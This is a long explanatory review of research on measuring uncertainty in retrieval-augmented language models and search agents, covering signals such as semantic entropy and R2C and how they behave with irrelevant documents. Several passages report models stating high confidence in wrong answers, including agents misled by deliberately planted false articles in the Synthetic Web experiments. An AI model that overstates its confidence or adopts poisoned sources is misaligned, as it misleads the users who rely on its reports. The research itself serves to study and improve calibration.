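In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested Llama2-chat with 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B on about 3,000 questions from each of three sets. NQ-open contains questions people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and PopQA contains factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure. Each model answered every question without a document, with a random document from the collection, with the results of three search methods, and with a document known to be the right one. BM25 searches by matching words, Contriever by comparing learned representations of meaning, and the third method re-sorts BM25's results with another model.

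They computed seven signals from ten sampled answers per question. Four use token probabilities: entropy over word sequences, semantic entropy, and a version of each that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning. The other three use only the text of the answers and measure how much they disagree. One of these, the sum of eigenvalues, treats the ten answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that are more similar:

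$$U_{\text{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k).$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. If the answers form groups with the same meaning within each group and unrelated meanings across groups, the score equals the number of groups. A score of 1 means that all ten answers agree, and 10 means that no two do.

| Model and questions | No document | Irrelevant | BM25 | Contriever | BM25, re-sorted | Right document |
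|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, NQ-open | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ-open | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.08 |

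Without a document, Mistral's ten answers to a PopQA question had about four different meanings on average. A random document reduced this number to 1.08, the same as the right document did. The average therefore didn't show whether the document contained the answer. With Llama2-chat, an irrelevant document reduced the number less than the right one did, so the number still partly reflected the document's quality.

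Irrelevant documents lowered average uncertainty in 36 of the 42 combinations of model, question set and signal, so Soudani and colleagues' conclusion that any document lowers measured uncertainty is nearly true. The six exceptions are all on TriviaQA and all involve signals based on token probabilities. For example, Llama2-chat's entropy over word sequences rose from 1.14 to 1.42. The three disagreement signals fell every time. AUROC also often dropped when a document was present, except when it was the right document.

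The prompt changed along with the documents, which makes the documents' effect harder to isolate. The model was instructed only to answer the question when it had no document, but to answer in at most 10 tokens, using the document or its memory, when it had one. That limit leaves less room for answers to differ, so the instruction may account for part of the drop. A model would also appear perfectly consistent if it responded to every irrelevant document with some version of "the document doesn't mention this".

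### Why the average falls when unchanged answers become less certain

When an irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, uncertainty mostly rose slightly. For Llama2-chat, it rose significantly in 15 of the 21 combinations of signal and question set and fell significantly in none. For Mistral on PopQA, the sum of eigenvalues rose from 1.22 to 1.45 on unchanged answers, while its average over all questions fell from 4.18 to 1.08.

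Both can be true because the unchanged answers are mostly to questions the model could reliably answer without the document, and their scores were already close to the minimum of 1. Suppose the model can reliably answer 20 questions out of 100, with an average score of 1.2, and guesses on the other 80, with an average of 5. An irrelevant document then raises the average for the first 20 to 1.4, but makes the model repeat a single answer to each of the other 80 instead of varying its guesses, so each of those scores 1. The overall average falls from 4.24 to 1.08.

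Mistral's real figures must look much like this. No score can be below 1, so the overall average can be 1.08 only if fewer than one answer in five stayed the same, word for word. The drop therefore comes from questions where the document changed the answer. The model was least certain about these questions to begin with, and a random document provides no new reason for certainty about them.

### Five axioms

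Soudani and colleagues also set out five axioms for how a good signal should change when a document is added to the prompt. In the first four examples below, the question is what Manchester United's stadium is called, and the document contains the correct answer, Old Trafford. The last column shows the sum of eigenvalues for Llama2-chat on PopQA, before and after adding documents. Contriever retrieved the documents for the first four axioms, and the fifth used irrelevant documents.

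| Axiom | Example | Uncertainty should | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer stays the same and the document supports it | Old Trafford both times | fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2. The answer stays the same and the document contradicts it | Wembley both times | rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| 3. The answer changes from one the document contradicts to one it supports | Wembley, then Old Trafford | fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
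| 4. The answer changes from one the document supports to one it contradicts | Old Trafford, then Wembley | rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| 5. The answer stays the same and the document is unrelated | Darwin both times as author of *On the Origin of Species*, with a document on another subject | stay level | 2.27 → 2.22 |

The third and fourth axioms follow from the idea that wrong answers should get higher uncertainty than right ones, while the other three are based on intuition.

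The score satisfies the first and third axioms, but so would any signal that falls whenever a document is added. It fails the second and fourth, which require a rise, and the other signals mostly fail them too. For individual questions, semantic entropy for Llama2-chat on NQ-open moved in the required direction 77% and 92% of the time under the first and third axioms, but only 34% and 36% of the time under the second and fourth. TriviaQA is again the exception, because entropy over word sequences did rise there when a right answer became wrong.

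The figures in the table come from a version of the test that doesn't check answers against the documents. It treats an answer as supported if it matches the reference answer and as contradicted if it doesn't. A wrong answer therefore counts as contradicted even if the search found nothing useful and the document gave the model no reason for doubt. The runs with the right document largely avoid this problem, and the score still fell from 3.57 to 1.45 when a right answer on PopQA became wrong. A second version of the test, which used an NLI model to compare answers with the documents, showed the same two failures.

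Mistral passed the fifth axiom with every signal on PopQA, but this is weak evidence because passing only required that the change not be statistically significant, and few of Mistral's answers stayed the same.

### When the document is wrong

The axioms assume that the document is correct and doesn't contradict itself. This is a reasonable starting point for a test on Wikipedia, but an agent on the open web can't rely on it. Suppose a model remembers that the town in the water example has 50,000 residents, reads the page with the old census figure, and changes its answer to 40,000. The page contradicts the first answer and supports the second, so the third axiom requires uncertainty to fall, even though the model has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A signal that satisfied all five axioms would be more confident in this error than current signals only if it followed the document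 more closely, which the first and third axioms favor.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, propose rules that don't make this assumption. If some of the retrieved passages support a false answer, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages, because it can't reliably tell which passages are true. Irrelevant passages shouldn't change the answer or the confidence. If no passage is helpful, the model should rely on memory.

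These rules have the opposite weakness, since people often use retrieval because a model's memory is out of date. A model that learned the old population figure in training would return to that figure whenever an old page and a new page disagreed. Neither set of rules uses evidence a person would check, such as the date of each page.

### Correcting a signal for the document

Soudani and colleagues turned their axioms into a correction that multiplies an existing signal $U$ by a factor. Let $r_1$ be the model's answer to question $q$ without the document $c$, and $r_2$ its answer with it. $E(r_1,r_2)$ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 whether the two answers mean the same, and $R(c,q,r)$ measures how well the document supports an answer. The corrected signal is

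$$U_{\text{corrected}}=\big(k_4-k_1E(r_1,r_2)-k_2R(c,q,r_1)-k_3R(c,q,r_2)\big)\,U.$$

They chose the constants on 300 validation questions from each set. The best version gets $R$ from MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against a source, and uses $k_1=k_2=0.05$, $k_3=0.90$ and $k_4=1.20$. In clear-cut cases, the factor is 0.20 under the first axiom, 0.30 under the third, and 1.15 under the second and fourth, so it depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer.

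The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy with documents from Contriever.

| Model | Questions | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | NQ-open | 0.675 | 0.759 |
| Llama2-chat | TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.798 |
| Llama2-chat | PopQA | 0.638 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-open | 0.657 | 0.697 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 0.685 | 0.701 |

The gains are substantial for Llama2-chat but much smaller for Mistral, which lost a little on TriviaQA. They don't come from fixing the second axiom. For Llama2-chat on NQ-open, the share of cases satisfying that axiom slipped from 34% to 33%, while the share satisfying the first rose from 77% to 88%. The formula can raise a score by at most 20%, too little to reverse the usual drop. In the table of axioms, the score under the fourth fell from 2.56 to 1.41, and multiplying 1.41 by 1.15 gives only 1.62.

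The correction therefore works mainly by lowering the uncertainty of answers that the document supports. This helps when the documents are reliable. But if MiniCheck found that the old census page fully supported the wrong answer, the correction would cut that answer's uncertainty by at least 70%.

### Do other and newer models behave the same way?

Some models do not become more confident when they read irrelevant documents. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine models medical multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to its top option. This design avoids the problem of answer length. The table compares results on 2,206 MedMCQA questions with no documents and with three irrelevant documents placed before the question.

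| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) | 51.5% → 51.8% | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.3% → 32.1% | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2% → 47.3% | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5% → 45.7% | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.62 |

Phi-3.5 became far more confident without becoming more accurate. Llama-2-70B and Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed in confidence, while Qwen2.5-72B became more confident in its wrong answers and gave many more of them. The effect therefore doesn't simply disappear in larger models. Ozaki and colleagues also tested a second dataset, PubMedQA, but the confidence figures they published for answers given with documents are copies of those for MedMCQA. Some of the entropies exceed the maximum possible with PubMedQA's three answer options.

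Liu and colleagues ran the closest replication on newer models. They tested stated confidence in Llama-3.1-8B and in a reasoning model of the same size, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received either one correct passage or the same passage with two unhelpful ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Irrelevant passages raised average confidence and lowered AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the reasoning model. Passages that supported a false answer barely changed average confidence but raised ECE by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the reasoning model, so the models were evidently wrong more often without stating lower confidence. This matches the failure of uncertainty signals to rise when documents contradict an answer, though every prompt here included the correct passage.

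Helpful documents don't always make a model more confident either. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) covers larger and newer models (Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B). It uses only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, so it tests the first axiom. The documents significantly raised the length-normalized log probability of the answer in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The average fell in four others, most clearly for Llama 4 on questions from Google, but all three models became much more confident on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA.

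*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight retrieval methods and found that higher accuracy often came with lower uncertainty, but this pattern did not hold when the documents were irrelevant or noisy. It measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answer options instead of one answer. The method uses past questions with known answers to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right option at a target rate, such as at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty.

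Suppose irrelevant documents make a model put 95% of its probability on a wrong option for a fifth of the questions. The right option then gets at most 5% on those questions, so the method has to include very improbable options to reach its target. The sets grow even though the model's probabilities have become more concentrated. If researchers recalibrate the method for each kind of document, larger sets can result from more confident errors, so set sizes aren't directly comparable with entropies.

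### Falling entropy after a useful call

In the experiments so far, a drop in uncertainty revealed little about a document's quality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found a more hopeful pattern in agents. They compared the text that an agent writes just before a tool call with the text it writes just after reading the result. If $H(r_{k-1})$ and $H(r_k)$ are the average token entropies of the two passages around the $k$-th call, the change is

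$$\Delta H_k=H(r_k)-H(r_{k-1}).$$

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned to use tools and run on three kinds of task, and a language model judged whether each tool call was useful. The table gives the average change.

| Model | Calls | Mathematics | Search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Useful | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.023 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not useful | +0.018 | +0.038 | +0.003 |
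| Llama-3.1-8B | Useful | −0.041 | +0.001 | −0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not useful | −0.001 | +0.033 | +0.002 |

Entropy fell after useful calls in five of the six comparisons and barely changed in the sixth, Llama on search tasks. In all six, it ended up lower after useful calls than after useless ones. These averages don't show how often a drop after a single call means the call was useful, which is the information a monitor would need.

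Li and colleagues then rewarded agents in training for calls that lowered entropy. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 42.4% on five sets of mathematics and search questions, compared with 38.9% for a standard training method, but it made twice as many calls. The reward also depended on the final answer, and an answer that didn't overlap with the reference received no reward, however much the entropy had fallen. The result therefore supports using falling entropy as an extra training signal when correct answers are available, but doesn't show that it would work without them.

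Some of the apparent conflict with the document-swapping experiments arises because the studies compared different things. Soudani and colleagues mainly compared having a document with having none, whereas Li and colleagues compared useful calls with useless ones. Good documents can lower uncertainty more than bad ones even if both lower it. Llama2-chat's uncertainty scores on PopQA fit this pattern. They were 4.25 with no document, 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with the right one.

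The two also measured different quantities, one the spread of short final answers and the other the entropy of an agent's running text. After a failed search, an agent may consider several ways to continue, so many different next words are plausible. A model that must answer immediately in 10 tokens doesn't have those options. This could explain why entropy usually rose after useless calls but fell with irrelevant documents. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring both quantities on the same runs.

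Plausible but false results remain a problem under either account. An agent that finds the old census page has a population figure to use in the division, so its entropy may well fall. A judge without the true figure would probably also call the search useful. The call would then appear to support the conclusion that falling entropy is a good sign.

### Scoring the document along with the answer

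An alternative is to estimate the quality of the document separately. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small network to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular model. To create the training data, they had the model answer each question from one passage at a time. The usefulness of the passage is

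$$v=\frac{a+e}{2},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $e$ is an NLI model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the passage supports the answer. The network learns to put more useful passages above less useful ones. For a new question with five passages, the highest predicted usefulness among them becomes the confidence score. This requires no sampling from the large model.

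The table gives AUROC averaged over six question sets.

| Signal | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over word sequences | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| P(True), with 20 examples | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage usefulness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Much of the advantage comes from RefuNQ, a set of questions about things that don't exist, where passage usefulness scored 0.80 to 0.82 and P(True) scored 0.62 to 0.68. Without RefuNQ, both score 0.80 for Llama, but passage usefulness still leads by about 0.05 for the other two models. Unlike the other signals, the network also had the benefit of training on graded answers for each model and question set.

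One experiment shows that support from a passage is a poor substitute for correctness. When the training passages were ranked only by how well each supported the answer, AUROC on the development questions dropped by 0.08 for all three models. Taking the maximum score over passages also has a drawback, because one useful passage produces the same score whether or not another passage contradicts it. Liu and colleagues found that such contradictions damage calibration most.

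*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) scores the search and the answer in separate steps. The first step applies conformal prediction to the search engine's scores. It uses questions with known sources to find a threshold that 90% of the correct passages exceed, then discards passages that score below it.

The filter's 90% guarantee means that a correct passage has a 90% chance of getting through. Geissler and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a guarantee that a passage above the threshold has a 90% chance of coming from the right source. If a search returned 100 correct passages and 900 incorrect ones, the filter might let through 90 of the correct ones and 300 of the incorrect ones, and only 23% of the passages that remained would be correct.

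Even the weaker guarantee fails if the search engine often misses the right passage, because the threshold then reflects only the questions on which the search worked. On two sets of financial questions, the filter found at least one trusted passage for 61% and 76% of the questions, below the expected 90%. Filtering also lowered the share of answers that a language model judged consistent, from 65% to 50% on one set and from 60% to 50% on the other. On sets where the search worked well, filtering raised this share by up to 6 percentage points.

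The second step uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. A simple classifier uses the amount of attention on each retrieved passage to predict whether the answer is consistent with those passages. Like the first step, it doesn't check whether the passages are true. Its AUROC reached 0.77 on questions from the datasets it was trained on, and dropped on others. A classifier that also used attention to the question and the instructions reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the first classifier because they suspect the second partly learned which subjects tend to produce errors.

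Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do separate support from truth. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents support it, and split its probability of being true into two parts:

$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful})+P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful}).$$

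For example, suppose a claim has a 0.9 probability of being faithful, and would be true with probability 0.95 if faithful and 0.4 if not. Its probability of being true is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.4=0.895$. A small model trained to check facts against a text estimates the probability that the claim is faithful. For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the probability of truth from semantic entropy if the claim is faithful and from the sum of eigenvalues if it is not. They convert each signal to a probability using graded examples, with faithful claims for the first case and unfaithful claims for the second.

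On ordinary short questions, the combined method brought only a small gain. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a signal picks out false claims, was 0.631 for the combined method and 0.629 for the best single signal. The largest gain over a single signal was about 0.03, for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

They also ran two tests in which they altered half of the retrieved passages. In one, they replaced those passages with unrelated ones. In the other, they had GPT-4o rewrite them with plausible errors, such as a different date or person. The table gives the same measure for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The measure depends on how common errors are, so its values are comparable only within a column.

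| Signal | Half the passages unrelated | Half the passages with false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the documents alone | 0.507 | 0.659 |
| Probability of the answer without the documents | 0.502 | 0.801 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| Combined method | 0.695 | 0.813 |

When the passages contained false facts, withholding answers based only on how little the documents supported them reduced errors no more than withholding answers at random. The most informative single signal was the probability that the model assigned to the same answer without the documents in the prompt. That was the weakest signal when the passages were merely unrelated.

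Fadeeva and colleagues adapted their method to the false passages by judging faithful claims with this probability instead of semantic entropy. A system could make that switch only if it had already identified its documents as unreliable. The check also depends on what the model learned in training. It can catch a false date for a famous battle, but not an outdated figure that the model also learned.

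## Perturbing a multi-step search

An agent that searches several times chooses its own evidence, whereas in the swapped-document experiments researchers chose it and the model only had to answer. The agent bases each new query on earlier results, so a small change in an early query can lead to different pages and a different answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) uses this sensitivity to measure uncertainty. Its method, R2C (retrieval-augmented reasoning consistency), changes one step of a finished run, lets the system continue from there, and counts how often the original answer comes back.

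### What fixed documents hide

A cheaper way to get repeated answers is to keep the documents from one run and sample only the last step again. Like other signals measured after the tool result has arrived, this misses any doubt about what the search could have found. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as an average over the sets of documents $z$ that the search might return:

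$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x).$$

Resampling the last step draws answers from $p(y\mid z^*,x)$ instead, where $z^*$ is the set of documents that this run found. Julka shows that an answer's probability differs between the two distributions by at most $1-p(z^*\mid x)$. The shortcut therefore introduces little error if the search nearly always returns the same documents.

Suppose the agent in the water example finds the page with the old census figure in 60% of its runs and a current page in the other 40%, and always copies the population it finds. If a researcher keeps the old page and resamples the last step, every answer is 150 cubic metres, so agreement is 1.0. Only 60% of complete runs would give that answer, and the difference of 0.4 is the largest the bound allows.

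### How R2C works

Each step of a run consists of a thought and a search query, except the last, which has a thought and an answer. The system first runs normally and produces the answer $y$ that needs a confidence score. R2C then picks one of three alterations at random.

Query paraphrasing goes back to a random search step, keeps the thought and rewords the query. Critical rethinking also goes back to a random search step, but prompts the model to reject everything found so far as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, whether or not that is true, and to write a fundamentally new query. Answer validation starts from the end of the run. The model summarizes the documents, checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and writes another query to improve the answer.

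After the alteration, the system continues as usual until it gives an answer. The confidence is a form of agreement across samples, but it counts how many altered runs return the original answer, rather than how many return the most common answer. A language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing.

For example, if a run used the old census page and answered 150, R2C might make ten altered runs. Four reword a query, and three of these find the old page again and answer 150. Three reject the earlier evidence, and all three find the current page and answer 120. The other three validate the answer, and two keep it. Five of the ten runs return 150, so the confidence is 0.5. Resampling only the last step would have given a confidence of 1.

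The score measures how well an answer holds up when the run is altered, not the probability that a fresh run would repeat it. A correct answer can score poorly, as in one published case where the question is who directed the 1987 thriller featuring the actor who played Bob Charles in a comedy series. In the original run, the model picks the wrong actor, Bryan Murray, but still gives the right director, Adrian Lyne. Only four of the ten altered runs return Lyne. In most of the others, the model keeps the wrong actor, searches for his thriller and ends up with another director. Soudani and colleagues count this as a failure of the score, although some doubt was reasonable because the original run relied on the wrong actor.

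### How the ordinary signals compare

They tested five systems that search while they reason. Self-Ask, ReAct and Search-o1 rely on prompts, while ReSearch and Search-R1 use models trained to search. All five used Qwen2.5-7B and retrieved three documents per search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each system answered 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions require chains of up to four facts. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five systems, with ten samples or altered runs per question.

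| Signal | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over word sequences | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| LARS, a trained scoring model | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Agreement, documents fixed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
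| Agreement, runs repeated from the start | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, runs resumed from a random step | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| R2C | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Semantic entropy reaches about 0.79 on single factual questions but is only a little better than guessing here. With ReAct, entropy over word sequences scored between 0.37 and 0.41, so wrong answers usually looked more certain than right ones. Soudani and colleagues attribute these poor results to the token probabilities. The table supports this explanation, since counting the distinct meanings without using probabilities scores 0.10 higher than semantic entropy.

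R2C beat every other signal in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and question set. The exception was Self-Ask on MuSiQue, where R2C scored 0.76 and agreement with fixed documents scored 0.81. R2C's average lead over P(True), the best earlier method, was 0.053, and the difference was statistically significant in eight combinations.

Keeping the documents fixed lowers AUROC on PopQA by 0.14 compared with complete runs. It makes almost no difference on HotpotQA and slightly raises AUROC on MuSiQue. The theory implies only that fixing the documents misses some of the uncertainty, and the missing part doesn't always help separate right answers from wrong ones.

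Methods that retrieved more documents tended to score higher. R2C retrieved an average of 24.7 different documents for one confidence score, compared with 16.4 for runs resumed from a random step, 15.4 for runs repeated from the start and 5.8 with the documents fixed, and the average AUROCs follow the same order. But R2C also makes the model criticize its own work, so the extra documents may not explain all of its advantage. For Self-Ask, answer validation alone did better than the random mixture of all three alterations.

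### Cost, other models and practical use

R2C's AUROC of 0.82 requires ten altered runs. With only three, its AUROC is about 0.77, roughly what the other agreement methods reach with ten, and it generates about 700 tokens instead of 1,700. On PopQA, where each question needs only one fact, R2C was no better than the other methods at the same number of tokens for three of the five systems. The token count also excludes the searches themselves, which could matter if a search is slow or expensive.

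Soudani and colleagues also tested two other models with the three prompt-based systems, and R2C kept its advantage. It averaged 0.81 with Gemma2-9B and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for runs resumed from a random step. Most of the lead with GPT-4o-mini comes from Self-Ask, which worked poorly with that model and got only 2% of the MuSiQue questions right. Without Self-Ask, the lead shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.03.

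They also used the score to decide when a system should withhold its answer. The system answered only if the confidence was at least 0.9, and a decision counted as right if it released a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. R2C made the right decision 80.3% of the time, and the best alternative 75.4%. But the five systems answer only about 28% of the questions correctly, so a system that never answered would be right about 72% of the time. On MuSiQue, never answering would score 87.2%, and R2C scored 87.4%. The gain was larger on PopQA, where never answering would score 62.8% and R2C scored 78.6%.

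The confidence scores can also help choose between systems. All five systems answer the same question, a language model groups answers with the same meaning, and the answer whose group has the highest total confidence is chosen. This answered 39.9% of questions correctly, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 37.0% for a language model told to choose. Picking a correct answer whenever any system gave one would have reached 47.4%. Without the grouping, R2C's scores gave 36.2%, so about half of the gain over the best single system comes from agreement between systems. Each system needs one original run and ten altered runs, so the method takes 55 runs per question.

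### When every query finds the same false page

R2C can reveal a bad source only if some altered run finds a better one. If each altered run has a 95% chance of ending on the old census page, all ten will return 150 about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), and the wrong answer will get a confidence of 1. Critical rethinking is the most promising of the three alterations because it sends the model to look elsewhere, but new queries won't help if the collection has no other page on the subject.

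Soudani and colleagues did not plant false pages, so their results don't show how often this happens. The closest measurement is Julka's, which covers systems that search again for each sample but don't deliberately change the query. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from six question sets five times. When the system searched for passages by similarity of meaning, all five answers agreed for 59% of the wrong answers. The share was 42% when it searched a graph of facts extracted from the passages. Taking more samples helped only a little. On one set, 68% of the errors from the similarity search still showed no disagreement after 20 samples.

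One question asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The answer is Seti I, but the search kept settling on Ramesses II, who has a temple next to it, and all five answers named him. Unanimous errors can also occur because the model repeats a mistake from memory or the reference answer is ambiguous, so Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on the share caused by a search that keeps failing in the same way.

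In a stress test, Julka also deliberately varied the documents, reducing their overlap between samples from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of unanimous errors didn't change. This result doesn't show whether R2C would help when samples share a false page. In the clinical part of the test, all 48 unanimous errors occurred when searches found nothing usable and the model then answered from memory.

Comparing the answer with the retrieved text can catch some errors that agreement misses. In 67 of the 141 unanimous errors with the graph search, including the one about the pharaoh, the passages contradicted the answer more often than they supported it. A false answer would also pass this check if a false page supported it. Julka found a case in which the answers agreed, the passages supported them and the graph contained a path to the wrong answer.

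In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles and gave agents a search engine for them. In the adversarial condition, they planted one false article at the top of the first search results, whatever the query. For example, several articles put the maximum penalty under an invented law at $2.5 million, but the planted one puts it at $8.7 million. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, even though the true articles were still available. People given the same tools got 93% of a sample of 50 questions right.

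The agents' stated confidence remained high, and they barely searched more. GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls per question, up from 6.45. In some runs it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. So finding a better source, which R2C relies on, is not always enough. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found a similar effect with a single retrieval, where misleading text raised confidence in wrong answers even when it made up only part of the context.

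Shah and Ozgur ran each agent ten times per question but report only accuracy and stated confidence, not how often the runs agreed on the false answer. None of these experiments therefore measures R2C's confidence in an answer from a false page that every altered query finds. Some evidence exists for the easier case, in which rewording changes the search results. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that adding retrieval made many errors that had persisted across differently worded prompts appear under only some wordings. The wording changed the retrieved document most often for the questions with unstable answers.

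### Confidence as a guide to when to search

An uncertainty signal may help an agent decide whether to look something up even if it isn't reliable enough to confirm an answer. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested this with models that their provider listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first answered from memory and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. They compared this policy with always retrieving and never retrieving on 3,000 questions, for a total of 27,000 combinations of question, model and policy.

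Stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.43 and 0.53. Gemini's average confidence was 0.875, for example, but only 37.5% of its answers exactly matched a reference answer. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so the true gap is probably smaller. Confidence was somewhat better for ranking questions, and low confidence predicted which ones would benefit from retrieval with an AUROC of 0.628.

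| Policy | Answer score | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The answer score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, and 1 is a perfect match. Retrieving only when the model's confidence was low used 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but 28.2% more tokens, because the model had to answer once before the system could decide whether to retrieve. This approach would save money only where searches cost more than tokens.

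The small gain in the answer score is weak evidence that confidence can identify which questions need retrieval. Only three of the 18 comparisons between this policy and always retrieving were significant, and one of those favoured always retrieving. GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.5% of its questions under the confidence policy, yet its average score rose by 0.016. Skipping retrieval on the other 1.5% could have added at most 0.015, if all those answers had gone from completely wrong to perfect. At least some of the gain must come from something else, such as chance or differences in the prompts.

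Sah and colleagues also compared the confidence policy with a random one that retrieved for the same number of questions. The confidence policy did better in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.024 on average. But the random policy reused answers from the other two policies, so this comparison includes the same unexplained gain. The AUROC of 0.628 avoids this problem because it comes from comparing the answers with and without retrieval.

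This policy makes one decision, before any search, but an agent that searches repeatedly has to decide after each result whether to continue. *DualStake* (2026) prompts Search-R1 to state its confidence after every retrieval, and reports that without further training, this leaves the agent's performance about the same.

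## Comparing models with and without tools

Looking things up may help an agent answer more questions correctly but also make it too confident in its wrong answers. Researchers can measure both effects by giving a model the same questions with and without the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues did this for search and a code interpreter in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026). Search raised the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter lowered it.

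### Search and code in one small model

The comparison covered three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. One answered directly, one had a prompt that let it use a tool, and one had also been trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The search questions came from NQ, the set of Google questions, and from HotpotQA. The code questions came from two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems.

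The measure is the average stated confidence on the set $W$ of questions that all three versions got wrong:

$$\text{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}c_i.$$

MCIP stands for mean confidence on incorrect predictions. Using the same questions for all three versions makes the comparison fairer, because a better version would otherwise be wrong on a different and probably harder set of questions. The table lists accuracy, then MCIP.

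| Questions | Tool | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
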